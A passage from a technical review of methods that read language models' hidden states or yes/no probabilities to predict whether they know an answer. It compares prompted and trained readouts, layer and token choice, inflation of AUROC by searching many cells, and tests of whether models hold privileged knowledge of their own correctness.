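These were difficult questions about obscure facts, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary ones. On Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues found P(True) about as good as their hidden-state method on three standard datasets, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True) and 0.91 to 0.97 for the hidden-state method. On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48 and the hidden-state method scored 0.93. A model that has learned a popular misconception will label it true, but a probe trained on examples of misconceptions can learn to recognise them.

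Two other studies measured what hidden states add once the output is available. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of the output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to output-based signals raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by at most 0.004 on a task where the output-based signals were already nearly perfect.

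Once the model has answered, a probe often adds little information beyond the answer's probabilities. Before the model answers, those probabilities don't exist, so even a probe that only predicts them is useful for saving the compute needed to generate a bad answer.

### When training is worth its labels

Training makes most sense when future questions will resemble the labeled ones. The best direct evidence is Wang and colleagues' comparison, in which a trained classifier usually beat Internal Confidence on the same labels. Training also takes little labor and computation. To label 160 questions, the model answers each one once and the answers are graded. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a direction from 10,000 stored hidden states in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

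Testing a readout can take more labels than training it. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the test set, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to reject a useless probe, but usually not to tell whether a probe at 0.73 is better than a prompted readout at 0.70.

Labels are also worth collecting if the questions involve popular misconceptions, since P(Yes) tends to rank such questions backwards.

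A probe trained on a single narrow dataset is a poor choice if the future questions are unknown or very mixed. A prompted readout is safer because it can't have learned the quirks of a training set, although it can still do badly on a new task. The other option is to train the probe on several datasets. In either case, a small labeled sample from actual use helps set the cut-off and check that the ranking still works.

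### Why the published AUROCs can't be ranked

On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report 0.804 for their trained direction, and Wang and colleagues report 0.715 for Internal Confidence. The nine-point gap doesn't measure the effect of training, because Wang and colleagues left out questions on which the model was inconsistent, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues kept every question and counted "I don't know" as wrong.

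Refusals alone could produce a gap of this size, even if the readout were no better at predicting whether an attempt will succeed. Suppose a readout has an AUROC of 0.70 at separating right answers from wrong attempts, and scores every refusal below every right answer. Every pair of a right answer and a refusal is then in the right order, so if a fifth of the "wrong" group are refusals, the overall AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76. If two fifths are refusals, it is 0.82.

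Other studies differ even in what they ask the readout to predict:

| Study | What the model has read | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A can-you-answer prompt with the question | Whether the model's greedy answer is right |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Three worked examples and the question | Whether the model's greedy answer is right |
| Cho and colleagues | The question and a supplied answer | Whether the supplied answer is right |
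| Armstrong and colleagues | The question and one option | Whether the option is right |
| Gekhman and colleagues | The question and a candidate answer | Whether the candidate is right, compared with others for the same question |

Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, far above anything Internal Confidence achieves. But their probe scores an existing answer, whose label would be the same for any model. Gekhman and colleagues' measure resembles an AUROC but only compares answers to the same question. A readout could therefore rank the answers to every question perfectly and still be useless for deciding which questions to look up, if its scores for easy and hard questions covered the same range.

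Even the two studies that predict from the question whether a greedy answer will be correct use different prompts and graders. A fair test would use both methods to score the same questions for the same model, with its answers labeled once. Since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have published their code and data, adding Internal Confidence to their comparison would take one extra pass through the network per question.

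## Finding the layer and token where the signal is strongest

Every readout needs a layer and a token position, and the best choice may differ between prompted and trained readouts. P(Yes) relies on the model's existing weights, which may not pick up the information until the last few layers. A probe learns its own weights, so it may be able to use the same information in earlier layers.

Models have different numbers of layers, so the tables below also give each layer's depth, which is its number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32, for example, is at 50% depth.

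### Prompted readouts

Chen and colleagues used labeled questions to locate the decision center in three models:

| Task | Model | Decision center | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, SciQ | All three | Near the last layer and last token | Near 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 27 of 32, fifth token considered | 84% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B, Qwen2.5-14B | "Lower layers" | No figure |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-3 3.8B | Layer 9 of 32 | 28% |
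| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 7 of 32 | 22% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-14B | Layer 23 of 48 | 48% |

All of these positions come from one study. Wang and colleagues later ran Internal Confidence on six datasets, but they kept the center in the corner of the layer-token grid and did not search for the best position.

A center near the corner can still be some way better than the corner itself. These are the AUROCs for the two larger models:

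| Model | Readout | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last cell | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.526 |
| | Internal Confidence | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| | Plain average of all cells | 0.659 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Last cell | 0.678 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| | Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| | Plain average of all cells | 0.670 | 0.595 | 0.640 |

Internal Confidence puts nearly all its weight on the last two layers and last two tokens. On TriviaQA, it scores 0.133 higher than P(Yes) read only from Llama's last layer at the last token, so most of the information P(Yes) carries about Llama's trivia knowledge must be in the cells next to that one.

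### How low the GSM8K center is

Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that the center for GSM8K is in the lower layers, but in their main heat map it is at layer 27 of 32 for Llama, which most people would call a high layer.

The two statements are compatible if "lower" just means lower than the corner, and the table above supports this reading. If the signal for GSM8K were only in, say, the bottom half of the network, Internal Confidence would miss almost all of it. But it scores 0.657 for Llama and 0.668 for Qwen, far above the last cell. For Phi it scores only 0.539, so Phi's center could be much further down.

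The heat map and the appendix may also describe different prompts. In an earlier version of the paper, every prompt included one positive and one negative example, and Llama's last cell had an AUROC of 0.622 on GSM8K. In the final version, Llama's prompt has no examples, and the last cell has an AUROC of 0.526. Both versions place the center at layer 27, so the heat map may have been made with the earlier prompt. The drop of almost 0.10 for the same cell, model and dataset suggests that the best position depends on the prompt as well as the task, though other changes between the versions could have contributed to the drop.

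It is unclear why the center would be lower for maths. The model may encode a problem's length and apparent difficulty fairly early, and the last layers may then shift the answer to "Yes" for nearly every problem, hiding the differences. This would fit Llama's overconfidence on other datasets, but nobody has tested it on GSM8K. Xiao and colleagues got their best results on GSM8K from the last few layers, but their models were rating an answer they had already written.

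Chen and colleagues show where the GSM8K center is but report no test result for a score centered there, so it is unknown how much worse Internal Confidence performs when centered on the corner instead.

### TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, the last cell tends to give a higher P(Yes) to questions the model doesn't know. For this dataset, Chen and colleagues used 100 labeled questions to find a new center for each model and computed Internal Confidence around it. The table shows the resulting AUROCs. "Last cell, reversed" is 1 minus the last cell's AUROC, which is the result of treating a low P(Yes) as a sign of knowledge.

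| Model | Last cell | Last cell, reversed | Score around the new center | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.396 | 0.604 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.632 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.580 | 0.599 |

Moving the center brings all three models above chance, with scores of 0.564 to 0.632. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, which leaves about 700 for testing. If about half of those are answerable, the standard error is roughly 0.02, so these scores are unlikely to be luck.

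The improvement over other methods is much less certain. Chen and colleagues write that Internal Confidence consistently beats the other scores, but for Qwen it does worse than predictive entropy, which needs no labels. Anyone with 100 labeled questions could notice that the last cell ranks them backwards and reverse the ranking. For Phi, that would work better than moving the center, and for Qwen it would work about as well. Only Llama clearly gains from moving the center.

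There are several possible explanations for the low centers, but no direct evidence for any of them. The first concerns when the model retrieves an answer. If the question is what happens when you eat watermelon seeds, the model may have retrieved the popular myth by the upper layers, along with the confidence people express in it, which pushes P(Yes) up. In the lower layers, it may have registered only that the question is unusual or sounds like a trick, which would be a better guide to whether it knows the answer.

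Another explanation is that P(Yes) in these layers isn't a judgment about the question. When Singh, Goyal and Sharma applied the logit lens to models of this size, the answer letters didn't become the top-scoring tokens until about layer 22 of 32. At layer 7, the gap between "Yes" and "No" may be little more than an arbitrarily weighted sum of activations that happens to correlate with some feature of the questions. A search over hundreds of cells would probably find such a correlation.

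Asking the model whether it is *unable* to answer could help distinguish these explanations. The ranking should reverse if P(Yes) at layer 7 reflects a judgment, and stay nearly the same if it reflects the question's wording or topic.

### Trained readouts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured how well their difference of means performed at different depths on the 10,000 TriviaQA questions reserved for choosing a layer. They tested every second layer in the four smaller models and every fourth layer in the two larger ones. At each layer, they fitted the direction on two thirds of the questions and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been the test set once.

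The AUROC was low in the early layers, rose, and leveled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was usually between the midpoint and the end. They then took the direction trained on trivia and looked for the layer at which it worked best on each of four other datasets. The table gives the depth of each best layer:

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Medals | Math operations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
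| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 44% | 94% | 88% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | 95% | 90% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) | 79% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B (64 layers) | 69% | 75% | 75% | 81% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 50% | 94% | 63% | 69% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B (36 layers) | 50% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 6% |

Some of these numbers look more precise than they are. When AUROC plateaus across layers, tiny differences decide which layer scores highest. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC is 0.802 at layer 14 and 0.803 at layer 16. The 95% for Llama 3.3 70B corresponds to layer 76, the last layer measured in that model, so the best layer could be later.

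To see whether the choice matters, compare the layer chosen on TriviaQA with the best layer for each dataset. Averaged over the six models, the gain in AUROC is:

| Dataset | Average gain from its own best layer | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Medals | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Math operations | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that a single layer per model comes very close to the best one for each dataset. Their results support this for Cities and Medals, which ask for facts as TriviaQA does, but not for arithmetic. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction has an AUROC of 0.835 on Math operations at layer 76 and 0.979 at layer 32. A researcher who measured only layer 76 would underestimate how well the method transfers.

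For five of the six models, the best layer for GSM8K is lower than the best layer for TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues found the same ordering with a prompted readout, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the words "Yes" and "No". But some of these layers are so low that the direction probably picks up a simple feature of the problem. Ministral's best layer for GSM8K is layer 2, where the model has barely begun to combine the words of the problem. The AUROC of 0.637 there could come from the problem's length or a few telling words.

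### The same pattern for a different task

Middle layers also do best when the readout has to judge whether documents answer a question. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a question with five documents. The documents either contained one answer, contained no answer, or contradicted each other. The researchers replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. For every layer, they then fitted a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to tell the three cases apart.

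In most models, accuracy peaked in the middle or upper middle of the network and then declined. Model size and further training made little difference to where the peak was. Four versions of OLMo-2-1B, from the base model to the fully instruction-tuned one, peaked in about the same place, though accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

There were exceptions:

- Falcon-H1-Tiny peaked earlier than any other model. It is a hybrid, which combines attention with Mamba layers that carry a running summary of the text. It is also the smallest of the 16, with 90 million parameters, so its size could be the reason instead.
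- OLMo-3.1-32B, the largest model, also peaked early. Huq and colleagues think its later training might explain this, but they didn't test the idea.
- Falcon3-7B-1.58bit stores each weight as one of three values, where most models use many thousands. A classifier based on its attention weights peaked very early, but the one based on its hidden states peaked in the middle as usual.
- Granite-3.1-8B had an irregular curve with large jumps between layers, so its best layer is harder to pin down.

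A middle layer is therefore a sensible first guess for a trained readout, but a new architecture needs its own curve.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found something similar for much more general tasks. They tested the hidden states from each layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping them by topic, and sorting search results. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

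Their explanation is that the last layer specializes in predicting the next word, while the middle layers keep the meaning of the text and drop distracting detail. As evidence, they measured how varied the hidden states of a prompt's tokens are at each layer. In models trained to predict the next word, the variety falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again later. In BERT, which learns by filling in missing words anywhere in a sentence, it dips only mildly. The models compared were small, with about 400 million parameters or fewer.

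A peak in the middle layers can't show that a model is assessing itself, because probes for two other tasks also work best there. In the document task, the correct label is the same for every model, and sorting texts by topic involves no self-assessment. A probe that only recognized a question's topic, or how obscure it is, would probably have the same curve, so the curve's shape can't confirm the suggestion by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that a model's understanding of its own ability emerges gradually over the layers.

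Scores for finished answers follow a similar pattern, with Armstrong and colleagues' direction doing best at 56% to 70% depth.

### Comparing prompted and trained readouts at the same layer

On trivia, P(Yes) works best in the late layers, while probes are already close to their best in the middle layers. This would make sense if the information is present by then but the unembedding matrix can't decode it yet. The studies don't prove this, because they use different prompts. Chen and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give it the question and let it prepare an answer. The two prompts may lead to different computations in the same layer.

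A direct test would use the can-you-answer prompt to compute P(Yes) at each layer and fit a probe to the same hidden states. With enough training questions, the probe should do at least about as well as P(Yes), since it could learn the same weights. If the probe scored 0.75 at layer 16 and P(Yes) scored 0.52, the information would be present but unreadable through "Yes" and "No". If both scored 0.52, a linear readout would find almost no signal at that layer, so a better lens wouldn't help.

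### The token position

There is less evidence about tokens than about layers, but a readout has to come after everything the model needs to judge the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior (2026)* shows this for multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on a model's hidden states predicted both its stated confidence and a calibrated confidence score. At the last token before the answer, layer 37 was best for both, and the probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence.

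The probes explained almost nothing at any layer when applied to the last token of the question, before the answer options. The model's confidence apparently came from comparing the options, which come after that token. Open questions have no options, so the end of the question may be late enough.

The layer and token that give the best reading of confidence may still predict correctness poorly. The highest AUROC for predicting whether the model would be right from the same token before the answer was only 0.59.

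Huq and colleagues compared the last token with averages over many tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the classifier was right 86% of the time using the last token, 64% using the average over all the document tokens, and 58% using the average over the last token of each document. Guessing would give 33%. The difference isn't surprising, because the documents came before the question in the prompt, so their hidden states can't reflect it.

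The order of the prompt's parts also affects the readout at the last token. A classifier that Huq and colleagues trained on prompts with the documents first was less accurate on prompts with the question first. Small wording changes had much less effect. Anyone who changes a prompt's layout should check the readout again, even if the last token is the same.

### How searching for the best cell inflates the result

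A search over many cells will find one that looks good even if none of them contains any information. For a useless readout, the standard error of the AUROC depends on the number of answerable questions, a, and the number of unanswerable ones, u:

standard error = √((a + u + 1) / (12 × a × u))

With 50 of each, this is √(101 / 30,000) = 0.058. A single useless cell will usually have an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56.

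Now suppose a researcher tests 32 layers at 10 token positions and reports the best of the 320 cells. If the cells' errors were independent, the luckiest one would typically be about 2.9 standard errors above 0.5:

0.5 + 2.9 × 0.058 = 0.67

This is about as good as Internal Confidence's real results on GSM8K, and it comes from pure noise.

In practice the errors aren't independent. Adjacent layers have similar hidden states, so a question that ranks too high at layer 20 will probably rank too high at layer 21. The 320 cells might then behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. The table shows the highest AUROC among cells with no signal, for 320 independent cells and, as an illustration, for 20 independent cells. Half the questions are answerable in each case.

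| Labeled questions | Standard error | Best of 20 | Best of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Adding questions helps far more than searching fewer cells. An uneven split between answerable and unanswerable questions makes the problem worse. With 20 answerable and 80 unanswerable questions, the standard error rises to 0.073, and the best of 320 cells with no signal would reach about 0.71.

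Chen and colleagues used 100 questions to find each TruthfulQA center. They report an AUROC of 0.632 for Llama and describe those 100 questions as held out from the test. If they were, the result is much stronger evidence than a similar score on the 100 questions themselves, which would have meant very little.

Even so, the exact positions are uncertain, and the centers at layers 9, 7 and 23 are best read as rough regions. If layers 5 to 12 all had a true AUROC of 0.63, some would still look better than others by chance on 100 questions, and the search would pick one of those. The score would still work on new questions, because any of the eight layers would have worked. But a second sample of 100 questions could easily put the center at layer 11 when the first put it at layer 7.

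Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer, so luck is a minor concern on that dataset. For the other datasets, they appear to have chosen the best layer using the same questions on which they report AUROC, which exaggerates the gains a little. On GSM8K, with about 8,000 problems and at most 20 layers tested per model, luck could raise the best layer's AUROC by up to about 0.02, which is too little to explain most of the larger gains.

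### Choosing a position without fooling oneself

The remedy is to choose the position on some questions and measure the result on others. A useless cell that scores 0.67 in the search will score about 0.50 on new questions. A full procedure would look like this:

1. Divide the questions into a set for choosing and a set for testing, with a separate training set if the readout is a probe. Keep near-duplicates together. Huq and colleagues made three versions of every question and put all three in the same set, so that the test never included a question the classifier had already seen.
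2. Choose the layer and token on the first set, and report the AUROC on the second. Report a fixed default there as well, such as the last cell, so that readers can see what the search gained.
3. Plot the AUROC for every layer tested, and say how far apart the layers are. A broad plateau and a sharp peak can have the same best layer, but only the plateau suggests that a nearby layer would work as well.
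4. Resample the questions used for choosing and repeat the search to see how far the best position moves.
5. Repeat the search for each task and each prompt layout, and also test the position chosen on one task on the others.

Shuffling the labels shows how high the best cell's AUROC can get by luck. The researcher assigns "answerable" and "unanswerable" to the questions at random, searches all the cells again, records the best AUROC, and repeats this a few hundred times. This accounts for the similarity between neighboring cells, so nobody has to guess how many independent cells there are. When Huq and colleagues ran a shuffled-label control, accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. Such a control tests the search as well as the classifier only if the researcher chooses the layer again after every shuffle.

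A probe's signal can be real but come from something trivial, such as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an average AUROC of 0.881 for its coding probe over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that uses only prompt length. The study also tests the probe after removing the effect of length from the hidden states, which is good practice, especially for early layers, where simple features are the most likely explanation. The reported spread of 0.008 comes from splitting the same 444 tasks in different ways, so the result could vary more on new tasks.

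Researchers can also give a classifier several layers at once instead of choosing one. Huq and colleagues found that using the three best layers raised validation accuracy from 0.73 to 0.80 for OLMo-2-1B, but changed it by no more than 0.02 for Granite-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The benefit may be small for most models, though using several layers removes the risk of picking a bad one.

A prompted readout's main advantage is that it needs no labels for a new task, and searching for the center gives that up. Chen and colleagues used 100 labeled questions to move the TruthfulQA center, not many fewer than the 160 that were enough for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues to train a probe on trivia. Someone with that many labels should try both the search and a probe, along with a reversed last cell, and compare them on held-out questions.

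## Testing whether the score reflects the model or only the question

A readout can have a high AUROC at a properly chosen layer and still contain no information specific to the model being tested. Most models can correctly name the capital of France but not the birth year of an obscure local politician, so a score that measured only how obscure a question is would predict which questions almost any model answers correctly.

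A score that reflects only the question would still help decide which questions to look up, although a small text classifier might provide it with less compute. It would not show that the model has self-knowledge. That claim requires privileged knowledge, which is information in a model's hidden states about its own correctness that nobody could recover by giving another model the same question. There is already some reason to doubt that the score reflects such knowledge, because classifiers that saw only an embedding of the question beat Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trained direction on TriviaQA.

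### How much the question explains

Seo and colleagues compute their AQE measure, short for approximate question-side effect, in five steps:

1. Have a model, here Llama-3-8B, answer every question, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from Llama's hidden state at the point where the answer would begin. Its AUROC reflects information about both the question and the model.
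3. Pass the same questions through sBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT can represent a question's topic and format but can't store many facts.
4. Train another network of the same design to predict Llama's labels from the sBERT numbers. Its AUROC is the AQE.
5. Subtract the AQE from the AUROC in step 2. The remainder is the estimated contribution of information about the model.

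For ParaRel, the hidden states give an AUROC of 0.888 and sBERT gives 0.826, so only the difference of 0.062 reflects the model. The table shows this comparison for four datasets, before and after Seo and colleagues removed some of the shortcuts. "New domains" means the training and test questions cover different subject areas. The Explain dataset contains requests for longer descriptions, such as an explanation of the novel *Breaking Dawn*. The last column is the AQE's margin over 0.5 divided by the probe's.

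| Dataset | Hidden-state probe | AQE | Share explained by the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 84% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 37% |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 62% |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or number questions, new domains | 0.728 | 0.616 | 51% |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 60% |
| HotpotQA, no yes/no questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 23% |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 56% |
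| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 64% |

On the original datasets, the question accounts for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Seo and colleagues also conclude that probes make more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are removed. This is true of ParaRel and HotpotQA, where the part of the advantage that the question doesn't account for grows. On Explain, that part shrinks from 0.153 to 0.067. On Mintaka, it hardly changes, from 0.104 to 0.112 after the cleanup. The 0.104 is calculated from the paper's AUROCs, but the paper reports it as 0.085.

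AQE could be too high or too low. sBERT probably can't distinguish a famous footballer from an unknown one with a similar name, which any larger model can do. AQE attributes that difference to information about Llama, though it is public information about the question. Some information is also present in both models. If Llama's hidden state encodes that Llama has a lot of information about Lincoln, and sBERT encodes that the question is about a president, the subtraction attributes the overlap entirely to the question. AUROCs also aren't additive, so the remainder is only a rough guide.

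Another result from Seo and colleagues is encouraging for readouts that need little or no training. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, fitting only the number of tokens and a cut-off. On ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original questions and 0.731 on new domains, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The score also beat the probe on the cleaned-up versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, but not on Explain. P(Yes) is also a single number and needs no fitting, but it could still be high for easy questions and low for hard ones in every model.

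### Reading one model to predict another

A model with about as much knowledge as the one under test is a fairer comparison than sBERT. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each model answered questions from five datasets with greedy decoding. TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual knowledge. HotpotQA does so here because the models answered its questions without the supporting documents. MATH and GSM1K test mathematics, and GSM1K is a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K. The models could write up to 32 tokens for a factual answer and up to 2,048 for a worked mathematics solution.

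The researchers then took the hidden state at the last token of each question, in every fifth layer, and fitted logistic regressions to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. A self-probe uses that model's own hidden states. A peer probe uses another model's hidden states for the same question but is trained on the same labels, so a peer probe for Llama might use Gemma's hidden states to predict whether Llama answers correctly. They also tried the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. They define the premium gap as the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe. If Llama's hidden states contain privileged knowledge, the gap for Llama should be positive.

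There was no reliable gap on the full test sets. Gemma had a positive gap of about 0.02 on all three factual datasets, but its hidden states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' successes, so it may represent questions better. The gaps for Llama and Qwen on the factual datasets ranged from −0.012 to 0.002, and no model had a positive gap on mathematics.

### Questions on which the models disagree

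Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the full test sets were obscuring an effect, because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones.

Suppose models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. There are 40 questions that both get right, 40 that both get wrong, 10 that only A gets right, and 10 that only B gets right. A readout that perfectly detected B's successes, but had no other information about A, would still predict A's successes with an AUROC of 0.80. On the 20 questions that only one model gets right, its AUROC would be 0, because it would favor exactly the questions that A gets wrong.

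The researchers therefore kept the probes they had trained on all questions but tested them only where the two models disagreed. They didn't retrain on those questions, since a peer probe could then have learned to reverse the peer's own signal. These are the premium gaps, averaged over layers:

| Dataset | Agreement | Gemma: all | Gemma: disagree | Llama: all | Llama: disagree | Qwen: all | Qwen: disagree |
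|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.010 | 0.015 |
| Mintaka | 77% | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 0.021 | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.020 | −0.007 | 0.015 |
| MATH | 72% | −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.011 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | 82% | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.014 | 0.012 | −0.011 | −0.060 |

Where the models disagree, all nine factual gaps are positive and statistically significant, and replacing logistic regression with small neural networks gave the same pattern. This is the best evidence so far that hidden states contain some privileged knowledge about correctness. The advantage is 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, which is its share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score.

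The AUROCs themselves are also low. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's score to a perfect score, which puts the outside probe at about 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation puts all nine self-probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57, so they do little better than guessing on the questions where privileged knowledge would matter most. A self-probe might do better if it relied more on the private part of the signal, but it learned from all the questions, where general difficulty is the more useful clue.

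The gap may also overstate how much a self-probe adds. A peer probe that picks up the peer's own knowledge is misled on these questions, as in the example with A and B, so part of the gap may come from the peer's privileged knowledge lowering the peer probe's score. That would still show that privileged knowledge exists, but a better measure of its value would be to fit one probe on the peer's hidden states and another on both models' hidden states, then compare the two on all questions.

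For mathematics, the evidence against a gap comes mainly from MATH, which has more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models. GSM1K has only 142 to 216, so a single AUROC there has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. Ashuach and colleagues think that a problem's structure determines its difficulty and that any model can detect that structure. The timing may also matter, because the probe reads the hidden state before the calculation begins, when it may not yet contain any information that other models lack.

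The researchers repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a peer. As a target, it had small but significant advantages on TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015) where the models disagreed, and none on Mintaka. As a peer, it was strong enough that the Mintaka gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were no longer significant. How private a model's knowledge looks therefore depends on which other models it is compared with.

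### The advantage grows with depth

In the first layers, the factual gap was near zero or slightly negative. It became reliably positive at about layers 10 to 15, which is 25% to 40% of the way from the first layer tested to the last, and kept growing towards the end of the network. The gap for MATH stayed around zero at every depth, and the gap for GSM1K was mostly negative.

Ashuach and colleagues connect this to how models recall facts. The early layers mainly process the question's wording, which is the same for every model. Later layers add what the model has stored about the subject, which differs between models.

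Averaging over layers therefore makes the effect look smaller. At the best layer, the factual gaps for the three smaller models were 0.03 to 0.08, although some of the increase could be luck if the researchers chose that layer using the same questions.

This pattern also affects the choice of layer for a readout. The AUROC of a trained probe levels off around the middle of the network, so any layer from there on will do for predicting success. But two layers with the same AUROC can contain different mixtures of public and private information, and the later one probably contains more private information, which makes it the better choice for studying self-knowledge.

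To test what information the probes used, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns, then trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original AUROC margin over 0.5 on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to 0.49, because words such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard a calculation is. For factual questions, then, much of what a probe detects is how the model responds to the subject, regardless of what the question asks about it.

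### Fine-tuned models as predictors

A probe can use only information that a hidden state already holds in an easily readable form. A model fine-tuned for the task can learn to extract more, so it is more likely to reveal any privileged knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict, with a "yes" or "no", whether a named model would answer a question correctly. (This Xiao is not the lead author of the EAGLE method.) In one version of the test, the predictors saw only the question. They trained each predictor on roughly 10,000 MMLU questions and tested it on about 3,500.

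They highlight that Llama3-70B predicted its own success with an accuracy of 77.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. These accuracies say very little. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so replying "yes" every time would have done as well. The AUROCs are more informative:

| Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
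|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Each model appears as a predictor once in each column, so averaging the columns cancels out any difference in general skill. The average AUROC is 0.742 when models predict themselves and 0.731 when they predict each other. With test sets of this size, each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.01, so the difference of 0.011 could be due to chance. It is also about the size one would expect if the models have a little privileged knowledge and agreement between them hides most of it.

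Training a predictor on other models' results can even improve it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It predicted Llama3.1-8B's success from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.781, against 0.735 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama's record. The combined training set was eight times as large, but most of it concerned other models. When the predictor was also given the answers, it scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. Much of what a predictor can learn about one model's mistakes evidently applies to other models too.

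Researchers have had the same argument more generally about whether models can predict their own behavior. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts, Binder and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so better than a different model fine-tuned to predict that behavior. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting similar models, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no self-advantage. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given a record of their past behavior predicted their own behavior less accurately (a correlation of 0.19 with actual behavior) than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same record (0.28).

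*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's own explanation of an answer was more helpful for predicting that model's behavior than an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. None of these four studies is about whether an answer is correct, so they are relevant to yes/no readouts only by analogy.

### Keeping the question the same

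All of these tests are attempts to subtract or balance out the question's influence. Another approach compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that the question's difficulty can't explain any difference in their scores. This is impossible for a readout taken before the model writes anything, because both answers have the same score, but it works for one taken shortly after the model starts to reason.

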